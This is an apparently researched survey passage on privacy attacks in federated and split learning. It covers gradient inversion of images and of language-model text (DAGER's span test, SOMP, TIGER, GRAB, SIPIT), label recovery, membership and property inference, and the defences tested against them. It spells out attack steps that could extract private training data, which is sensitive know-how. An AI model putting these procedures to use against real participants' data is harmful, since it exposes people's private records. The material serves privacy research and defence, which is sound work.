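Guo and colleagues tested how much the gradient contributes to GGL, an attack that searches only over the generator's input z and gives the generator the label. When they replaced the observed gradient with random noise, GGL still produced plausible images of the right kind of object. The label and the generator were enough to produce such images, so a convincing image from GGL is not evidence that the gradient revealed anything beyond the label.

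This changes how to interpret a result in *CENSOR* (2025). Only GGL, of the five attacks tested, produced high-quality images after the first few rounds of training. An attack whose images hardly depend on the gradient should keep producing good images as gradients become less informative.

Guo and colleagues conclude that attacks with generators pose a minimal threat. They found that attacks that adjust the generator's weights could recover actual pixels, but only from networks with sigmoid activations. More recent results on transformers suggest that this conclusion is too general.

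### Vision transformers with low-rank adapters

Many developers now adapt a large pretrained model instead of training one from scratch. With LoRA (low-rank adaptation), they freeze the original weights and train only pairs of thin matrices, whose products they add to those weights. Participants in federated learning then send gradients only for the thin matrices and a few other parameters. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) attack a vision transformer trained this way. At the largest setting they use, LoRA cuts the gradient from about 21 million numbers to 3.5 million.

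A vision transformer divides an image into square patches, treats each as a token, and adds a position embedding, a vector that marks where the patch belongs. The weight gradient is a sum over patches, so their order affects it only indirectly, through the frozen position embeddings, and earlier attacks often returned the right patches in the wrong places. Badiya and colleagues have the server add trainable position embeddings to every block. Each position then has its own gradient, which the attacker matches alongside the LoRA gradients. The rest of the attack is GIAS with known labels.

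| Images | Batch size | GIAS | GIAS with position gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (32 × 32) | 1 | 15.8 dB | 25.9 dB |
| CIFAR-10 (32 × 32) | 4 | 12.1 dB | 21.0 dB |
| Cars (64 × 64) | 1 | 9.0 dB | 20.8 dB |
| Faces (128 × 128) | 1 | 11.7 dB | 19.5 dB |
| Faces (64 × 64) | 32 | 10.6 dB | 11.9 dB |

Both columns use the same kind of generator and the same labels, so the additional detail must come from the position gradients. For single faces and cars, that detail was enough to identify the person or the car. The generator matters too, since GradViT, an attack without one, reached only 16.6 dB on single CIFAR-10 images even with the position gradients.

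The size of the gain depends on the set-up. The CIFAR-10 figures for single images come from a model pretrained on ImageNet. With a model pretrained on CIFAR images, the position gradients raised the score by only 2.6 dB, to 17.7 dB. The main experiments also start both thin matrices at random values. Starting one at zero, which is standard practice, lowered the best score from 25.9 to 23.5 dB.

Badiya and colleagues call the server honest-but-curious because it announces the architecture in advance and the change slightly improves accuracy. But Geiping and colleagues rule out changing the architecture to suit an attack, and a server that adds parameters to learn more from the updates is closer to an active attacker. A client would still have trouble objecting, since trainable position embeddings in every block are also a legitimate design.

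### What a similarity score measures

PSNR compares images pixel by pixel. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows, and LPIPS compares the activations that the two images produce in a pretrained network. A more successful attack has higher PSNR and SSIM and lower LPIPS.

A low PSNR can make a reconstruction seem better than it is. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so a blank square in the average colour has a mean squared error of about 0.06 and scores about 12 dB. But PSNR can also fall sharply when a legible picture is shifted by a few pixels. Geiping and colleagues found that reconstructions from their trained ResNet looked better than those from the untrained one, despite scoring almost 6 dB lower. *Enhancing Privacy against Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2022) also calls mean squared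 error inadequate, because reconstructions are so noisy, and proposes a measure based on total variation instead.

Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*, checked such scores against human judgement. They attacked 14 image classifiers, asked five people about each reconstruction, and ranked the classifiers by how often people recognised the content. They then compared this ranking with each score's ranking using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.29 for SSIM and 0.40 for LPIPS. The best existing measure reached 0.56, but it compares whole collections of images, so it can't show whether a particular person's photograph leaked. A classifier can therefore look safer than another on the usual scores while leaking more that people can recognise.

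Human recognition also has limits as a measure of privacy. For ordinary objects, Sun and colleagues asked whether people could name the class. An attacker who started with the label already knew the class, so recognising a dog in the reconstruction may tell them nothing new. For faces, they asked whether the original and the reconstruction showed the same person, which is much closer to what an attacker would want to know. Sun and colleagues note that what counts as private depends on the task, and that in some tasks it is the number of objects. *Beyond Gradients* (2022) shows an earlier method's reconstruction that contains three dogs, while the original photograph has two.

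## How is text recovered from a language model's gradients?

The simplest leak reveals which tokens a text contains. A language model looks up each token's vector in its embedding table. This lookup is a linear layer whose input x is one-hot, with a 1 at the token's index, so the gradient xᵀδ is zero in every row except that token's. The table's gradient, summed over a batch, therefore has non-zero rows only for the tokens that occurred. Anyone who sees it can list those tokens, but can't tell their order or which sentence each came from.

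Position embeddings can also reveal the order of the tokens. Some models learn a vector for each position and add it to the token's vector, so both receive the same error signal. If the batch is a single text in which no token repeats, each token's row in the token-embedding gradient equals its position's row in the position-embedding gradient, and an observer can recover the order by matching the rows. Feng, Chegne and colleagues note in *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2024) that participants can prevent such leaks by freezing the embedding layers, without making the model less useful.

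Many models have tied embeddings, meaning they use one table for both input and output. The softmax gives every token some probability, so every row of a tied table receives a gradient. In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) still recover a list of tokens from these gradients. They take the rows with the largest gradients, estimate how much each row's token contributed as an input, and drop the tokens whose estimated contribution is near zero. They expect this to find most of the real tokens along with some false ones.

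### Why gradient matching struggled with text

To recover text by gradient matching, an attacker adjusts embedding vectors instead of pixels, then replaces each vector with the token whose embedding is nearest. Small errors matter more than they do in images, because a slightly wrong vector can produce a different word. Word order is even harder to recover, because token embeddings outweigh position embeddings, so the search often finds the right words in the wrong places.

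TAG (Deng et al., 2021) added absolute differences to the attack's measure of distance between gradients and gave more weight to layers near the input. LAMP (Balunović et al., 2022) alternates between adjusting the vectors and rearranging the tokens, and uses a second language model to favour fluent text.

Researchers usually score such attacks with ROUGE, reported here on a scale from 0 to 100. ROUGE-1 measures the overlap in single words or tokens between the original and the reconstruction, and ROUGE-2 measures the overlap in adjacent pairs. On single short sentences given to BERT, an early language model, TAG scored 78.9 on ROUGE-1 and 10.3 on ROUGE-2, while LAMP scored 89.6 and 51.9. With eight sentences in the batch, LAMP's scores fell to 52.9 and 13.1.

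### Testing every token

These figures come from *DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024), whose own attack relies on tokens being discrete. GPT-2's vocabulary has only about 50,000 tokens, so an attacker can test every one. The attack starts from the same low-rank structure as SPEAR, but uses the finite vocabulary where SPEAR needs the zeros of a ReLU.

The test uses the weight gradient of an attention layer's query matrix. By the product formula, each column of this gradient is a weighted sum of the vectors that entered the layer, so it lies in their span, the set of all vectors that scaling and adding them can produce. If the batch has fewer tokens than the vectors have entries, and the error signals are linearly independent, the columns span the same space as the inputs. The vector of every token in the batch then lies in that space, while a randomly chosen vector has probability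 zero of lying in it.

Suppose a batch has two tokens, with vectors (1, 2, 0) and (3, −1, 0). Their span is the plane where the third coordinate is zero. The candidate (1, 2, 0) lies in the plane and passes, while (1, 2, 1) is at distance 1 from the plane and fails. A token that isn't in the batch would pass only if its third coordinate were zero. But if the batch had a third token whose vector was outside the plane, the span would be the whole three-dimensional space and every candidate would pass.

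For models like GPT-2, which predict each token from the ones before it, the attack has four steps:

1. Compute the span of the columns of the query gradient in the first attention layer.
2. For every token in the vocabulary and every position, calculate the vector that would enter this layer. Keep the tokens whose vectors are within a small distance of the span.
3. Run each possible opening token through the first block, and test the result against the span from the second attention layer's gradient.
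4. Extend each surviving opening with every token that passed at the next position, and test again. Stop when nothing can be extended.

The last two steps work because each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The vector that enters the second layer at a given position therefore doesn't depend on later tokens, so the attacker can check the beginning of a sentence without knowing how it ends. In a batch of 32 sentences with 391 tokens in total, the first test reduced about 50,000 possible opening tokens to fewer than 300, and the second left exactly the 32 correct ones.

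The attack doesn't compute gradients for guessed text, and it doesn't need labels or sentence lengths. It also doesn't need embedding gradients, so freezing the embedding table doesn't stop it. BERT is harder to attack because each token attends to the tokens both before and after it, so the attacker must test whole sentences. Recovery was near-perfect for one or two sentences, but for eight sentences from Rotten Tomatoes, a set of film reviews, ROUGE-1 was only 37.1.

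### Too many tokens for the span

The hidden dimension, the number of entries in each token's vector, limits the batch size. It is 768 for the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 for LLaMA-2 7B. The ROUGE-1 scores below for large batches are from Petrov and colleagues, and the typical sentence lengths are from Feng and colleagues.

| Data | Words per sentence | GPT-2, 32 sentences | GPT-2, 64 | GPT-2, 128 | LLaMA-2, 128 |
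|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (linguistic examples) | 5–9 | 100 | 100 | 30.3 | 99.5 |
| SST-2 (film-review phrases) | 3–13 | 100 | 92.9 | 13.7 | 98.2 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 14–27 | 98.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 99.7 |

The paper's headline result, a ROUGE score above 99 for batches of up to 128, holds for most of the LLaMA-2 results but not for the largest GPT-2 batches. Sixty-four sentences from Rotten Tomatoes normally contain more than 768 tokens, so the gradient reaches full rank and the test accepts every candidate. The attack then ignores the gradient's 20 weakest directions so that the test can still reject some candidates. With this change it scored 30.3 on CoLA, where it would otherwise have scored zero. The attack also perfectly recovered single legal texts of 512 tokens from GPT-2, so length alone isn't an obstacle.

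So wider models, which are usually more capable, leak more text to this attack. LoRA lowers the limit on the number of tokens, because the test uses the gradient of a thin matrix and the token count must stay below that matrix's rank. At rank 256, ROUGE was about 95 for batches of four sentences. The test would be nearly useless at rank 4, but *MineGrad* (2026) recovers four tokens from each block's gradients at that rank and uses several blocks to recover more.

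The span test can also work with FedAvg. If the vectors entering a layer hardly change during local training, the total weight change is still a weighted sum of those vectors. After ten passes over 16 film reviews in batches of four, ROUGE-1 was 95.4. With a learning rate five times as high, it fell to 84.2.

### Separating mixed texts

*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) replaces the strict test with a ranking. Each attention head has its own slice of the query gradient, and the attack first ranks tokens by how well they fit these slices. It then assembles candidate sentences from the best tokens, with help from a language model. Finally, it computes each candidate's gradient and looks for a small set that together explains the observed gradient. To build this set, it repeatedly picks the candidate that best matches the unexplained part of the gradient, refits the weights of all candidates chosen so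 far, and subtracts their contributions. In Li and Li's tests, removing this last stage reduced performance more than removing any other part.

The gain was largest on long texts. The table gives scores for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on IMDB film reviews cut to at most 512 tokens. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that the recovered and original texts share in the same order, allowing gaps.

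| Reviews in the batch | DAGER, ROUGE-L | SOMP, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.4 | 89.3 |
| 8 | 39.2 | 73.5 |
| 16 | 31.6 | 76.4 |

The rank limit doesn't explain all of this gap. Four reviews contain at most 2,048 tokens, half of GPT-J's hidden dimension, so the span test should still work. Li and Li's reimplementation of DAGER also scored only 84.8 on batches of 16 short CoLA sentences, although Petrov and colleagues had recovered such batches perfectly from LLaMA-2, which has the same hidden dimension. Some of SOMP's advantage may therefore come from comparing it with a weaker version of DAGER.

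Shrikanth and colleagues recover exact sentences from batches that exceed the limit, and their attacker is another participant, not the server. Every participant receives the model before and after each update and can calculate the average gradient from the difference. By subtracting its own contribution, the attacker gets the average gradient of all the others. (The paper calls this FedAvg, but each participant sends a single gradient, as in FedSGD.)

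The attack infers word order from the gradient of the output matrix. Since δ = p − y, the sign-reversed gradient for an output token is the sum of the final activations at every point where that token came next, minus a background term from all the model's predictions. If the activation after "the patient has" points in a similar direction to the sign-reversed gradient for "diabetes", that is evidence that "diabetes" came next. The attack combines this evidence with a language model's probabilities to propose sentences.

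To check a candidate sentence, the attacker computes the gradient that sentence would have produced and looks for its contribution at several of the sentence's tokens. These contributions must all appear on about the same scale. The attacker then subtracts the gradients of the confirmed sentences and searches again, much like the cascade that Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi use for images. With up to four times as many tokens as the hidden dimension, the attack recovered up to 80.2% of the sentences exactly and produced no false ones. Earlier attacks recovered none exactly. Hiding individual updates from the server wouldn't prevent the attack, because it uses only their average. Freezing the input embedding table would remove part of the evidence for the check, which uses the gradients of those embeddings.

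### Noise, rounding and dropout

A test with a fixed threshold is sensitive to small errors. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) instead minimizes the distance from the span. The attack starts from 500 random vectors for each token and adjusts each one so that the activations it produces in the first 15 layers are as close as possible to the corresponding spans. It keeps the best result and only then looks up the nearest token. Unlike DAGER, it needs to know the batch size and the length of each text.

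The table gives ROUGE-1 scores for the two attacks on Gemma 3 4B, using 16-token texts and adding random noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of the gradient.

| Noise σ | DAGER, 1 text | TIGER, 1 text | DAGER, 8 texts | TIGER, 8 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7 | 98.8 | 85.8 | 92.2 |
| 0.00001 | 0 | 97.4 | 0 | 83.9 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 94.1 | 0 | 27.8 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 71.1 | 0 | 19.4 |

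The paper's claim that TIGER scores above 70 with noise of up to 0.001 therefore holds only for a batch of one. Scores near 20 may mean little. On a related model that attends in both directions, LAMP scored about 23 on batches of 16 texts both with and without noise, which suggests that much of its score came from common words rather than the gradient. Noise had little effect on Gemma's accuracy until σ exceeded 0.01, ten times the largest value in the attack tests, so participants may be able to add considerably more noise than the tests used.

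Rounding alone can make DAGER's fixed test fail. With gradients stored in BF16, a common 16-bit format, TIGER's score on batches of four fell only from 99.1 to 94.5, while DAGER's fell to zero. But Petrov and colleagues had reported ROUGE above 99 for DAGER on larger models at 16-bit precision. The choice of threshold may explain the difference. If so, DAGER's failure was due more to its settings than to information lost in rounding.

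TIGER also improves recovery from models that attend in both directions. On 16 texts of 16 tokens each, without noise, it scored 60.3 to LAMP's 23.3. It requires the reconstructions to account for the whole span together, to stop several of them from converging on the same text. Without that requirement, ROUGE-1 on batches of four longer texts fell from 72.2 to 41.4.

Feng and colleagues study frozen embeddings and dropout, two other obstacles in ordinary training. Dropout sets a random selection of activations to zero at each training step so that a network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. An attacker who guesses the correct text therefore still gets the wrong gradient unless they drop the same activations. Their attack, GRAB, treats the unknown selection as another set of numbers to adjust during gradient matching. It also searches systematically for a better word order.

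On single CoLA sentences, with BERT's embeddings frozen and dropout active, GRAB scored 87.7 on ROUGE-1. Without estimating the dropout, it scored 76.9, about the same as LAMP. For batches of 32, it scored 53.8 on ROUGE-1 and 30.9 on ROUGE-2 without being given the labels or any sentence length except the longest. Dropout is a weak defence because GRAB can estimate it, and Feng and colleagues found that raising the dropout rate to 0.4 made the model useless. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) proposes disguising the tokens instead.

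### From activations to text

DAGER finds only the space that a layer's input activations span. An attacker who obtained the activations themselves would have an easier task, provided that different texts always produce different activations. It isn't obvious that they do, because many steps in a transformer discard information when taken alone.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in a language model that attends only backwards, any two different prompts give different final activations at their last tokens with probability one. The result holds for randomly initialised weights and after any finite number of ordinary gradient steps. The proof assumes that every component is real-analytic, a kind of smoothness that softmax and the activation function GELU have but ReLU lacks.

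The argument uses the squared distance between the two prompts' activations, which is a real-analytic function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, and a random draw of weights has zero probability of landing in that set. The distance isn't zero everywhere because some weights separate the two prompts, for example by making the last token attend to the first position where the prompts differ. Gradient steps cannot concentrate a spread-out distribution of weights on the measure-zero set, so the result still holds after training.

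The conditions exclude special cases, such as two tokens with identical embeddings, where swapping the tokens changes nothing. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, while real models round their numbers. GPT-2's final activation has 768 entries, or 12,288 bits at 16-bit precision, but specifying an arbitrary prompt of 1,024 tokens takes about 16,000 bits. Some long prompts must therefore share an activation, although most of them would be gibberish. Nikolaou and colleagues made billions of comparisons on six language models and found no collisions.

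The theorem proves that the information is present, but not that anyone can extract it. To recover a prompt, the paper's algorithm, SIPIT, needs a layer's activations at every position, not just the last position. It tries possible first tokens until one reproduces the first activation, keeps that token, and moves on to the second position. DAGER uses the same left-to-right search, but SIPIT requires each candidate to match a particular vector rather than lie in a span. The number of trials grows only in proportion to the prompt's length. Nobody has found an efficient method that works from the last activation alone.

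Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested a slower approach on ten-token prompts, using the final-layer activations of the smallest GPT-2. For each position, the method adjusts an embedding vector by gradient descent until it reproduces the known activation, then tests the nearest tokens. With 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidate tokens, it recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly. Doubling the steps raised this to about 84%, and testing up to 10,000 candidates as well raised it to 97.5%. SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts used to compare the methods and was at least 27 times faster. The slower method's failures therefore came from its search, not from missing information in the activations.

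The attacker can also detect a failed recovery by running the recovered tokens through the model and comparing the resulting activations with the known ones. If every token is correct, the two match almost perfectly. One wrong token creates a mismatch that grows along the prompt, and by the end the error is about ten orders of magnitude larger than in a correct recovery.

Słowikowski and Majewski conclude that sensitive words are the easiest to recover, because most errors involved common tokens such as "the", "and" and commas. They attribute these errors to the many similar embeddings around common tokens. But they didn't divide the error counts by how often each kind of token occurs, so common tokens would have the most errors even if every token were equally hard to recover. With SIPIT, common words were no harder to recover than rare ones.

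## What do gradients reveal about labels and other facts about the data?

If a classifier trains on a single example with cross-entropy, an observer can work out the label and the network's predicted probabilities from the gradient, without the input or the weights. The bias gradient of the last layer is the error signal p − y, and its only negative entry marks the correct class. Adding 1 to that entry gives p, the predicted probabilities. In the worked example, the bias gradient is (0.7, −0.7), so the label is the second class and the predicted probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3.

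*iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) shows that the weight gradient can reveal the label too. By the product formula, column k of the last layer's weight gradient is δₖx, where x is the activation that enters the layer. Every column is a multiple of the same x, so the correct class's column points in the opposite direction to all the others. If x has no negative entries, as after a ReLU or a sigmoid, the correct class is the one whose column has negative entries. In 1,000 runs on untrained networks, this rule found the label every time on three image datasets. Deep Leakage from Gradients, which searches for the label along with the image, found it in 79 to 90% of cases.

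The rule requires one-hot targets, because a target spread over several classes can make several entries negative. Non-negative activations matter less, because with three or more classes an observer can look for the one column that points opposite to the rest. The worked example has only two classes and an input with a negative entry, so its columns, (1.4, −0.7) and (−1.4, 0.7), are negatives of each other and don't show which class is correct. The most restrictive condition is that the gradient must come from a single example.

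### Counting the labels in a batch

In a batch, the bias gradient is an average, and attackers usually recover how often each label occurs, not which example carries it. (The cascading attack by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi is an exception, because it recovers each example together with its label.) If gₖ is the bias gradient for class k and p̄ₖ is the average probability that the network gave that class, the number of examples with label k in a batch of B is

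nₖ = B(p̄ₖ − gₖ)

The attacker knows gₖ and usually B, but not p̄ₖ. *Breaking Secure Aggregation* (2024) identifies this gap as the main obstacle. A negative gradient entry proves that its class is present, but a positive entry can occur whether or not the class is present. When the worked example's batch also contains (1, 1), with the first class correct, the summed bias gradient is (0.21, −0.21). The first entry is positive even though the first class is present, because the probabilities for that class add up to 1.21, and 1.21 − 0.21 gives the correct count of one.

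An untrained network gives every class roughly the same probability, so p̄ₖ is easy to guess. For trained networks, Chen and Vikalo (2024), in *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning*, run a small set of similar images through the model to estimate how much probability it gives each wrong class for images of each class. This yields one linear equation per class, which they solve for the counts by least squares. The table gives the share of labels their method recovered from batches of 32 (SVHN), 64 (CIFAR-10) and 256 (CIFAR-100). The untrained networks in the table use ReLUs.

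| Model under attack | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one local epoch | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Untrained, ten local epochs | 100% | 94.6% | 98.1% |
| Trained to 90% accuracy, ten local epochs | 75.6% | 83.3% | 72.6% |

As a model becomes accurate, its gradients shrink, and small errors in the estimated probabilities matter more.

Some federated systems encrypt only the last layer's gradient, since encrypting everything is expensive. Zhang and Chow (2024), in *GDBR*, recover label counts from an earlier layer instead. For one unit of a linear layer without a bias, multiplying each entry of the weight gradient by the matching weight and adding the results gives

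Σⱼ Wⱼₖxⱼδₖ = zₖδₖ

The attacker estimates a typical zₖ from other images and divides by it to get the unit's error signal. The attacker then uses the known weights of the later layers to find the error signal at the logits that would have produced it, and gets the counts from the formula for nₖ.

On batches of 64, this attack scored 81 to 95% on five combinations of network and dataset. The score divides the overlap between the true and recovered labels by their union, so 81% means that about 89% of the labels were right. Using random noise for the estimates worked nearly as well as using real images. But the attack targets a freshly initialised model in the first round. The server also chose only positive weights for the last layers and replaced a pooling layer in some networks. These choices make the server closer to an active attacker than the paper's term "semi-honest" suggests.

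Counting labels is harder in a well-trained model. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, attacked a sketch classifier that was 97.5% accurate. Clients trained only its last layer, and one client held five sketches from five different classes. Picking the classes with the five most negative entries in the bias gradient found four of the labels. It missed "line", whose entry was slightly positive because the model had misclassified the client's triangle as a line. A rule that also used the size of the weight gradients found all five, but only when one setting was within a narrow range, and the attacker would have had to guess that setting.

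When the server saw only an average over five or ten clients, another attack recovered 75% of the label counts, less than the 80% it would have scored by assuming that all classes were equally common. This failure was partly due to the test, in which the researchers gave clients the sketches that were hardest for the model, while the attack compared their gradients with those of typical sketches. The attack was better at detecting which classes were present. With two or more clients, it never reported either of the two classes that no client held.

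The single-client experiment also shows that labels can leak even when the inputs don't. Gradient matching with the recovered labels produced a neat triangle and a five-pointed star, although the client's "triangle" was a single diagonal stroke. The reconstructions averaged 8.7 dB PSNR, worse than a blank canvas at 10.4 dB. Supplying the true labels instead made almost no difference. Many sketches of the same class produce nearly the same last-layer gradient, so the gradient identifies the class far better than the drawing.

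### Labels in split learning

In split learning, two organisations that hold different data about the same people train one network together. For example, a media platform knows what its users watch, and an advertiser knows which of them bought a product (the labels). The platform runs the first layers and sends the advertiser an activation for each user. The advertiser runs the remaining layers, computes the loss, and sends back a separate error signal for each user at the point where the network is split, so averaging does not hide the labels from the platform.

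Li, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning*, write this error signal as

g = (p − y)∇h

where p is the predicted probability of a purchase, y is 1 for buyers and 0 for everyone else, and ∇h is the derivative of the logit with respect to the activation. Only the factor p − y depends on the label. Suppose purchases are rare, and the model gives a buyer a probability of 0.10 and a non-buyer 0.05. The factors are −0.90 and 0.05. If ∇h is about equally long for both users, the buyer's error signal is 18 times as long. It also points the other way, provided that ∇h has a similar direction for both.

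Li and colleagues found that both conditions held well enough on an advertising dataset. They measured leakage by AUC, the probability that an attack gives a random buyer a higher score than a random non-buyer. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An attack using only the error signal's length had an AUC above 0.9 throughout the training steps they examined. An attack using its direction had an AUC of 1, but they gave that attacker one buyer's error signal. Without it, an attacker can divide the error signals into two opposing groups and assume that the smaller group contains the buyers.

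These attacks become less reliable as the label holder runs more layers. If the label holder applies only a softmax, the platform can read the label from the one gradient entry with the opposite sign, with up to 100% accuracy according to *LEA* (2026). But *HASSLE* (2025) reports that direction-based attacks become significantly worse when there are many classes and the label holder has more than one layer. An attacker can also train a substitute for the label holder's layers and test which label best reproduces the error signal. One such attack works mainly when the label holder's part is shallow, according to *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026).

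The problem also affects large language models. *Label Privacy in Split Learning for Large Models with Parameter-Efficient Training* (Zmushko, Mansurov and colleagues, 2024) studies customers who fine-tune a model on a provider's server with LoRA and keep only the labels private. In a sentiment task, the error signals formed two clusters, one per label. The provider can use the clusters to tell which texts share a label, but must still work out which cluster is positive. Across three models, including LLaMA-2 7B, the worst leakage score during training was 86 to 99%. Some of the attacks behind these scores used activations, so the scores don't measure leakage from the error signals alone.

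A customer can hide the error signal g by sending g + z to one server and g − z to another, where z is strong random noise. Backpropagation is linear in the error signal, so averaging the two results gives the correct gradient. A classifier trained on the noisy vectors predicted the label correctly at most 50.4% of the time when the two labels were equally common. The method works only if the servers don't compare what they receive. The activations need separate protection because they also come to reveal the labels during training.

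When the party that runs the first layers of a split language model holds private text, the activations alone reveal most of it. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models*, recovered 94.2% of tokens from GPT-2's activations and 97.4% when they added the gradients. The share of 32-token documents they recovered perfectly rose more, from 13.7% to 37.8%, mostly because small gains in per-token accuracy compound over 32 tokens. If errors were independent, these token rates would give about 15% and 43% of documents without errors.

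### Was this record used?

Membership inference means determining whether a particular record was in the training data. The answer alone can be sensitive, for example if the model was trained only on data from patients with a certain disease. The task is easier than reconstruction because the attacker already has the record and needs only a yes or no answer.

In *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) used the words that embedding gradients reveal to test whether a record was in a training batch. Two participants trained a model together, and one of them, the attacker, checked whether every word in a candidate record appeared in one of the other participant's batches. This test never misses a record that is in the batch, but a large batch contains so many words that other records also pass. For reviews of health services, precision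 (the share of positive answers that were correct) fell from 0.92 with batches of 32 to 0.62 with batches of 512. For users' lists of visited places, which are more distinctive, it was still 0.91 with batches of 500. The gradient alone would not have shown which places belonged to the same user.

The attack in *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a test much like DAGER's span test to the candidate's hidden vector, but it checks one known record instead of searching for an unknown text. It doesn't need embedding gradients. *FISGuard* (2026) reports that the attack separated members from non-members well on every model and dataset in the original tests. It also argues that any fully connected layer may be vulnerable if it receives private representations directly and the server sees its gradient. Attackers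 can also combine evidence from many rounds. *United We Defend* (2026) describes attacks that track statistics over the course of training, such as an example's loss, as stronger than attacks that use individual updates.

### Does the data have a given property?

Property inference asks about a trait of the data, such as whether a batch contains photographs of a certain person. The trait need not have anything to do with the model's task. The attack by Melis and colleagues has three steps:

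1. Collect examples with and without the trait.
2. Compute the current model's gradients on batches of each kind, and repeat this as training proceeds.
3. Train a classifier to tell the two kinds of gradient apart, and apply it to the other participant's updates.

The attack was tested on small networks that classified faces by gender, age and other attributes. It detected race or eyewear with an AUC of 0.91 to 1.0 when every face in a batch had the trait, even though these traits were almost uncorrelated with the model's task. It also detected particular people when they appeared in only half of a batch's photos, with an AUC above 0.8 for three of the five people tested. By tracking the attack's scores over time, the attacker could see when a person first appeared in the data.

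Melis and colleagues explain this by looking at the activations. In a gender classifier, the early layers grouped faces by race, and only the later layers grouped them by gender. A network can therefore learn features that its task doesn't require, and the gradients carry information about them. An active attacker can strengthen this effect by also training its own copy of the model to recognise the trait it wants to infer, then sending the resulting updates. These train the shared model to separate data with the trait more clearly from data without it.

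The attack can work on averaged gradients from which few individual images can be recovered. With 12 participants and batches of 32, the attacker saw an average over roughly 350 faces, and the AUC was still about 0.8. Geiping and colleagues could recover only a few recognisable images from the average gradient of 100. Performance fell with more participants, although the attack could still identify some review writers among 30 participants. With FedAvg and only a few participants, it detected two people who made up 80% of one participant's photos, but failed to detect two others. A failed attack may mean only that the network didn't learn to separate the trait the attacker was looking for.

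*IntraShuffler* (2026) describes a related attack on updates that clients have made noisy and anonymous. The attacker trains a model on similar public data to infer broad properties of each client's data, and links updates from the same client across rounds.

*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that property inference is usually not a significant privacy risk, because it reveals something about a whole dataset rather than a particular person. The paper makes an exception for federated learning when one client's data concern only a few people, as a phone's photo library might. But if the server averages the updates first, the attacker may learn that someone's photos include a certain person without knowing whose photos they are.

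Protecting individual records doesn't prevent property inference. Record-level differential privacy adds noise so that adding or removing any one record barely changes what an observer sees. This limits membership inference, but a trait shared by hundreds of records can remain visible. Participant-level differential privacy hides a participant's whole contribution, which limits both attacks but requires much more noise. When Melis and colleagues tried it with up to 30 participants, the model failed to learn. They expect reasonable accuracy only with thousands of participants.

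## How much leaks under realistic training, and how is leakage measured?

Many of the strongest attacks use the exact gradient of a single batch. In practice, a participant often sends the weight change after many local training steps, perhaps rounded or with added noise, and the server may see only the sum of several participants' changes. Researchers disagree about how much this protects the data. In *SoK*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested passive attacks on image classifiers and concluded that gradient inversion is "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, whose cascading attack recovers large batches exactly, conclude that researchers have underestimated the leakage. Much of this disagreement comes from testing different networks and attacks, but the findings on local training steps do conflict.

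### Larger batches and images

A larger batch mixes more examples into the same number of gradient entries. Du and colleagues attacked ResNet-18, a common image classifier, with batches of 1 to 100 images and resolutions from 32 × 32 to 512 × 512 pixels. Gradient matching worked well only for images smaller than 64 × 64 in batches of fewer than 30. Even recognisable reconstructions could lack private details, such as the time on a clock whose outline was visible.

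Two theorems offer only limited explanations of such failures. Du and colleagues prove that if a batch contains more numbers than the network has parameters, different batches can produce the same gradient. For the digit classifier in the original federated learning experiments, with 1,663,370 parameters and 784 pixels per image, this guarantees ambiguity only for batches of more than 2,121 images. Failures at much smaller sizes must have other causes, such as different batches with nearly identical gradients or a search that gets stuck.

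Guo and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error of gradient matching that grows with the square root of the total number of pixels in the batch. The limit applies to the total distance between the true and reconstructed batches, which grows at this rate even if the error per pixel stays the same. An upper limit also can't show that an attack must fail, because the actual error could be lower. The limit therefore doesn't prove their conclusion that larger batches are harder to attack.

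The amount of mixing needed also depends on what the attacker wants to learn. Mo and colleagues found that images were very difficult to recover from a small network once the gradient contained ten times as much other data, but inferring an attribute such as race became hard only at 30 to 50 times as much.

### Several local steps

After T local steps, the server can calculate the total weight change,

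w₀ − w_T = η Σₜ g(wₜ), for t from 0 to T − 1

where η is the learning rate and g(wₜ) is the gradient at the weights reached after t steps. The server knows only the first and last weights. An attack that treats the total as a single gradient at w₀ is therefore looking for the wrong thing, and the mismatch grows with T.

Du and colleagues had a client train on the same four small images at every step. The LPIPS distance between the originals and the reconstructions rose from 0.02 after one step to 0.12 after two and 0.25 after eight. They regard anything above 0.1 as unrecognisable. Guo and colleagues attacked similar images using Geiping and colleagues' method. Even when the server knew the client's training settings and could simulate its steps, the reconstructions scored only 11.5 to 15.2 dB PSNR, compared with about 12 for a blank square. Guo and colleagues recommend several local steps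 as a defence.

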